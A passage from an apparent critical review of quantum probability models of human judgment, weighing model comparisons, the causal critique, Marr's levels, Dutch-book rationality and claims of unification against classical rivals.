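Pothos and Busemeyer cite several comparisons that take complexity into account and still favour the quantum model. In one, by Busemeyer, Wang and Shiffrin (2015), people planned whether to play a second gamble if they won or lost the first, then made the actual decision, which did not always match the plan. The study compared the quantum model with one from standard decision theory, which can explain a changed plan by supposing that a win or loss moves the point from which people measure gains. The result answers the objection that quantum models fit better only because they are flexible. But the study tested only one classical account of changed plans, and not a classical model in which making the plan itself alters later preferences.

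The comparison by Kvam and colleagues (2015) is closer to the central dispute. People watched moving dots and rated their confidence about which way most of them were going. In one condition, they had to choose a direction first, then watched for longer before giving the rating. In a Markov random walk, evidence moves a person's state up or down a scale, and a choice only reveals which half of the scale the state is in, so confidence averaged over both choices should be the same as when no choice was required. It was not, and the Bayes factor favoured a quantum walk for most participants.

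But the Markov model failed because it assumed that choosing does not change the state. If people paid less attention to the dots after committing themselves, a classical walk would also produce a difference. A later study by Busemeyer and colleagues (2019) is more impressive. They estimated both models' parameters from two time intervals and used them, unchanged, to predict confidence at a third, where the quantum walk predicted better. More flexible models usually do worse in such a test because they fit chance variation in the first two intervals. Again, the test would be stronger if it included a Markov model in which choosing has an effect.

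Busemeyer and Wang (2018) made a similar comparison with survey-like questions. In two large experiments, one on public health messages and one on computer-generated characters, people answered four yes-or-no questions in six different pairings. Quantum models predicted the answers better than Bayesian networks did. The six tables contain 18 independent frequencies. A single joint distribution for four questions has 15 free numbers, but it requires each question to get the same share of yeses in all three of its pairings. If a question about a character's intelligence changes how people see its attractiveness, any Bayesian network that doesn't include that influence will fail to account for the answers.

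One older comparison did include classical rivals in which order matters. Trueblood and Busemeyer (2011) studied how people judge guilt when they hear the prosecution's and defence's evidence in different orders. They compared a quantum model with a model that averages the evidence and with an anchoring-and-adjustment model, in which each piece of evidence moves the current opinion by an amount that depends on where the opinion already is. The quantum model did better than both. This is stronger support than doing better than a model with no order effects, though neither rival was designed to explain how giving an answer changes a person's mind.

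In 2024, Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues applied these ideas to probability judgments in a model called the quantum sequential sampler. It combines quantum rules for probability with a process in which people gather support for a response step by step, so it also predicts how long they take. Its main rival was the Bayesian Sampler, in which people recall a few examples and adjust the proportion they find using their prior expectations. The quantum sampler accounted better for one of the largest collections of such judgments.

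This result answers the earlier complaint that the quantum theory had no counterpart to the noise in classical models. But it does not show how much of the improvement comes from quantum probability, because the new model also allows ordinary Bayesian reasoning and has a richer account of how people turn a belief into a response. Attaching the same response process to a classical theory would test this. The Bayesian Sampler also treats each judgment as a new sample, so it is not a classical model with state change, and Pothos and Busemeyer note that models of its kind have done little to explain the effects of question order.

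Their review explains the quantum models' run of wins by acknowledging that most quantum modelling has concentrated on situations that seemed to show interference or a change caused by measurement. It is unsurprising that the models describe these situations well, so the number of wins is little evidence of how they would do on judgments chosen at random.

### Causes

Lee and Vanpaemel think quantum models cannot explain human choice, even in principle. They borrow an argument that the physicist E. T. Jaynes made against quantum mechanics itself. If people sometimes answer yes to a question about Gore and sometimes no, a classical modeller suspects a further factor, such as an earlier question about Clinton, and tries to work out its effect. The quantum modeller, they argue, accepts the probabilities as final. They compare the theory to Orwell's newspeak because it has no vocabulary for asking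 about the missing cause. They think a model should explain the fuzziness of people's thoughts rather than assume it.

This criticism goes too far, because a quantum model can include causes. In the model of the face experiment, the payoffs determine part of the rotation, so changing them changes the prediction. Classical models also contain unexplained probabilities. The repeat-choice tree, for instance, does not explain why one person departs from a private opinion and another does not.

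The charge is fairer when applied to how some quantum modellers interpret their models. In the 2022 review, Pothos and Busemeyer say that a person in a superposition has no answer yet, rather than one the researcher doesn't know. They present this as mathematically required by the Kochen-Specker theorem. The theorem shows that, in spaces of three or more dimensions, not every possible question can have a definite answer in advance if each answer must stay the same whatever compatible questions accompany it. But a two-question poll doesn't require answers to every possible question, and people's answers may depend on the accompanying questions anyway. The three-type model fits the Clinton and Gore poll while assuming that every respondent has a definite opinion. Researchers who thought a theorem had ruled out hidden opinions would have no reason to look for them, which is the outcome Lee and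 Vanpaemel fear.

### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a mental ability. The computational level covers what problem the mind is solving and why its solution is a good one, the algorithmic level covers the steps, and the implementation level covers how the brain carries them out. Pothos and Busemeyer classify their models, like Bayesian ones, as top-down accounts that start from abstract principles and defer questions about the brain.

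Navarro and Fuss reply that this works for Bayesian models because classical probability is the right tool for everyday inference. Statisticians use it, and hardly anyone analyses ordinary data with quantum probability. In their 2022 review, Pothos and Busemeyer answer that quantum reasoning can be rational too. They argue that quantum probabilities satisfy the rules that keep a person from being tricked into a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

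The Linda example shows the limits of this defence. The two-dimensional model gives "bank teller" a probability of 0.024 and "feminist and bank teller" 0.093. Suppose someone treats these as fair prices for tickets that pay one pound. A bookmaker sells them the "feminist and bank teller" ticket for 9.3 pence and buys the "bank teller" ticket from them for 2.4 pence. If Linda is both, the two payouts cancel. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, the person owes a pound. They lose at least 6.9 pence in every case. They can avoid this loss only if "bank teller" means something different on the two tickets, which is roughly what Pothos and Busemeyer suggest about Linda. Pothos and Busemeyer concede that treating the questions as incompatible is a mistake where the facts are easy to check, as with the hair and eye colour of Scandinavians.

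A better answer to Navarro and Fuss is that quantum reasoning may require less mental capacity, because many incompatible questions can share a space with few dimensions, while a joint distribution needs a probability for every combination of answers. This might help a mind with limited capacity, and it would explain why people who are unfamiliar with a subject show more of these effects. However, models with the smallest spaces don't fit most surveys, and the larger ones that fit have much less of this advantage.

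Navarro and Fuss think that the models belong at the algorithmic level, as descriptions of a process that doesn't always give good answers. But they think the formalism doesn't show what interference corresponds to in the mind, or why some states interfere and others do not. Love adds that a theory stated only at the computational level is isolated from evidence about attention, response times and the brain. Marewski and Hoffrage ask for models that specify how people search for information and when they stop, preferably within an architecture such as ACT-R.

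Pothos and Busemeyer accept much of this. They point out that incompatible questions have to be handled one at a time, so the order of projections could be the order of steps in thought. The Schrödinger equation could also describe deliberation. These ideas are promising, but the theory does not specify the order. To explain the conjunction fallacy, they assume that people consider the likelier description first. Kaznatcheev and Shultz object that quantum theory gives a person no way to find out which description is likelier before making a judgment. In their reply, Pothos and Busemeyer concede that they added this assumption to the axioms.

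The psychological explanation can also seem unconnected to the geometry. People supposedly find it easier to picture Linda as a bank teller once they have thought of her as a feminist, because feminists have all sorts of jobs. Hampton finds it unclear why this should make an unlikely job more likely. ACT-R describes the mental process much better than the quantum models do, because it specifies each retrieval from memory. Other classical models describe the process no better than the quantum ones, and the general classical model that records every past answer only looks up frequencies.

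Some commentators think that quantum modellers should also make claims about the brain. Hameroff argues that if thought follows quantum mathematics, the brain is probably a quantum computer. Mender fears that the models would need a new kind of dualism if there were no quantum processes in the brain. Neither conclusion follows, because the same formulas can summarise the behaviour of an ordinary network.

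In *Distinguishing two (unsound) arguments for quantum social science*, the philosopher Rasmus Jaksland (2023) rejects two broader attempts to base social science on quantum mechanics. One, which he finds in Alexander Wendt, appeals to quantum physical effects in society. The other, which he finds in Karen Barad, appeals to quantum metaphysics even where the physical effects are negligible. Quantum cognition doesn't depend on either argument, since the case for it rests on how well the probability rules fit behaviour. But in the target article, Pothos and Busemeyer mention the transistor and the laser as part of the theory's appeal. Those inventions are good evidence for quantum theory as physics, but they are not evidence that its probability rules explain how people answer opinion polls.

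### One principle for many findings

Advocates now rest much of their case on unification. Pothos and Busemeyer argue that psychologists had explained the conjunction fallacy by similarity, the disjunction effect by a failure to think through consequences, and question order by the thoughts an earlier question brings to mind. Quantum theory attributes all three to interference between incompatible questions. *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme* (Huang, Epping and colleagues, 2025) extends the survey to conceptual combinations, similarity, causal inference, memory and perception, and compares quantum and non-quantum models in each area.

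Some of these connections are real. Amos Tversky found in 1977 that people judge Korea more similar to China than China to Korea. If similarity were a distance, the two judgments would be equal. In the quantum model, a person who knows little about Korea represents it by a line, and represents China, which they know better, by a plane. Projecting from the line to the plane gives a similarity of $\cos^2\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between them. In the other direction, the person might be thinking of any aspect of China, and the projection reaches $\cos^2\varphi$ only for the aspect closest to Korea. If their thoughts are spread evenly over the plane, the average is half as large. The rule that explains order effects in polls also explains an asymmetry in a different task, and it connects the direction of the asymmetry to how much people know.

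A theory unifies most convincingly when it carries numbers from one area to another. Newton's account of falling bodies and planets would have been much weaker if each planet had needed its own law of gravity. In quantum cognition, what moves between tasks is mainly the mathematics:

| Finding | Representation | What researchers choose or fit |
|---|---|---|
| Question order | Incompatible questions, any number of dimensions | Belief vector and angles, though the QQ equality needs neither |
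| Attacks on faces | Four axes and a rotation over time | Payoff parameters and the strength of dissonance reduction |
| Second gambles | Four axes and a rotation over time | Nine parameters, including a phase |
| Korea and China | Subspaces of different sizes | Number of dimensions for each country |
| Guppies as pet fish | A model with a different structure | A separate set of parameters |

The models for faces and gambles have the most in common, but even between these two, only the direction of the pull between beliefs and actions carries over. Researchers estimate its strength separately for each task.

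Quantum models of the same finding sometimes differ even in their main principle. In memory experiments, people study a list and later say whether a word was on it, whether it is merely related to words on it, or whether it is either of these. The probabilities of a yes to the first two questions often add up to more than the probability of a yes to the third, although no word can be both. Brainerd and colleagues (2015) explained this with a quantum model in which the questions are compatible, while Denolf and Lambert-Mogiliansky (2016) used one in which memory for exact wording and memory for general meaning are incompatible. Both appear in the 2022 review as quantum accounts. If the same finding can come from compatible or incompatible questions, it can hardly be evidence that interference is the common cause.

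Causal reasoning raises a similar question. An earlier account had four separate parts, one classical and three heuristic, which Trueblood and colleagues (2017) replaced with a single family of models. The family ranges from models in which all the questions are compatible to models in which all are incompatible, with mixtures in between. This is tidier than the four-part account, and the comparison with classical models took model complexity into account. Love had predicted in 2013 that successful models would end up mixing classical and quantum probability. But a family that ranges from fully classical to fully quantum can fit many patterns of reasoning, and its unity depends on a rule for where each person and problem belongs.

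Researchers do not yet have a rule for what makes two questions incompatible, which Pothos and Busemeyer call the key weakness of quantum models. Khalil argued that the questions about Clinton and Gore are not incompatible, because one can judge Clinton without thinking of Gore. Pothos and Busemeyer replied in 2013 that the order effect shows they are. Using incompatibility to explain the order effect is then circular, unless the order effect for a pair of questions also predicts something else about the same pair.

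Yearsley and Trueblood found that order effects and conjunction fallacies occurred together, and that the fallacies stayed within the limits the quantum model sets. However, Boyer-Kassem and colleagues reported answers that contradict the link between the two. There is also evidence that people are more likely to treat questions as incompatible when a problem is unfamiliar or they make less effort. Researchers can measure familiarity beforehand, so it could provide the missing rule for predicting when people will treat questions as incompatible.

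The classical models are no better than the quantum models at carrying parameter values from one task to another. Costello and Watts explain several biases with a single rate of error in reading memories, but they need a higher rate for future events than for the weather. The repeat-choice trees cover question order and little else. ACT-R has the widest scope, but its account of question order still has no fitted values to compare with those from other tasks.
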